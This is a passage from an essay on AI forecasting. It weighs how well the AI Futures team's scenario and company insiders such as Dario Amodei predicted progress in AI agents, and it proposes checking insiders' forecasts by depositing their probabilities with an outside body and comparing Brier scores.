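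However, the team graded its own work, and only for the period that was easy to predict. The scenario's distinctive claim is that progress will speed up sharply in 2027, once AI takes over research. Many less dramatic forecasts would also have predicted that agents would improve steadily in 2025 and 2026, so getting this right is only weak evidence for the speed-up. The constant 65% has the same weakness, because nobody knows whether reality will fall further behind or catch up when the scenario accelerates. METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that it may be catching up.

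### Do insiders forecast better?

There is little evidence about whether people inside the companies make better forecasts than outsiders, though they ought to if secrecy leaves outsiders with old information. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose probabilities are reliable, and company staff rarely publish probabilities with dates.

Some public predictions have clearly been wrong. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, this was not true of the software industry as a whole. In October Amodei said it was true inside Anthropic, where he may have had the best information. An insider can foresee changes at their own company and still misjudge how quickly others will follow.

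Insiders' record looks better on the acceleration of 2026. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing it for months before METR's study, which surprised the AI Futures team. In spring the team had noted that some company researchers it respected expected automated AI research sooner than it did, but it chose to give their view little weight. With hindsight, it should have given it more. But Anthropic's employees also claimed that AI made them 12 times as productive, so they were right that work was speeding up but much less reliable about how much.

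The team's reasoning about those researchers is sensible but limited. If nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would happen, so the fact that some do is some evidence that it will. It is weak evidence, because companies with thousands of employees will nearly always have some who expect it soon. The proportion who expect it, and whether that proportion is growing, would be more informative.

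Kokotajlo's best-known success is evidence against the importance of secrets, because he wrote the 2021 scenario from public information before he had worked at OpenAI. But the tournament forecasters who dismissed an Olympiad gold medal in 2022 could not have known about the reasoning methods that OpenAI was working on a year later. An employee who knew about them could have raised their estimate well before outsiders had reason to. It is unknown whether any employee did, because none seems to have published a forecast at the time.

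A company could test whether its private information helps its staff make better forecasts, without revealing its methods. Staff could record probabilities for events such as a model reaching a given score on a named public benchmark by a named date, deposit them with an outside organization, and publish them after that date. Outsiders could answer the same questions, and comparing the two groups' Brier scores over a year or two would show how much the private information improved the forecasts.
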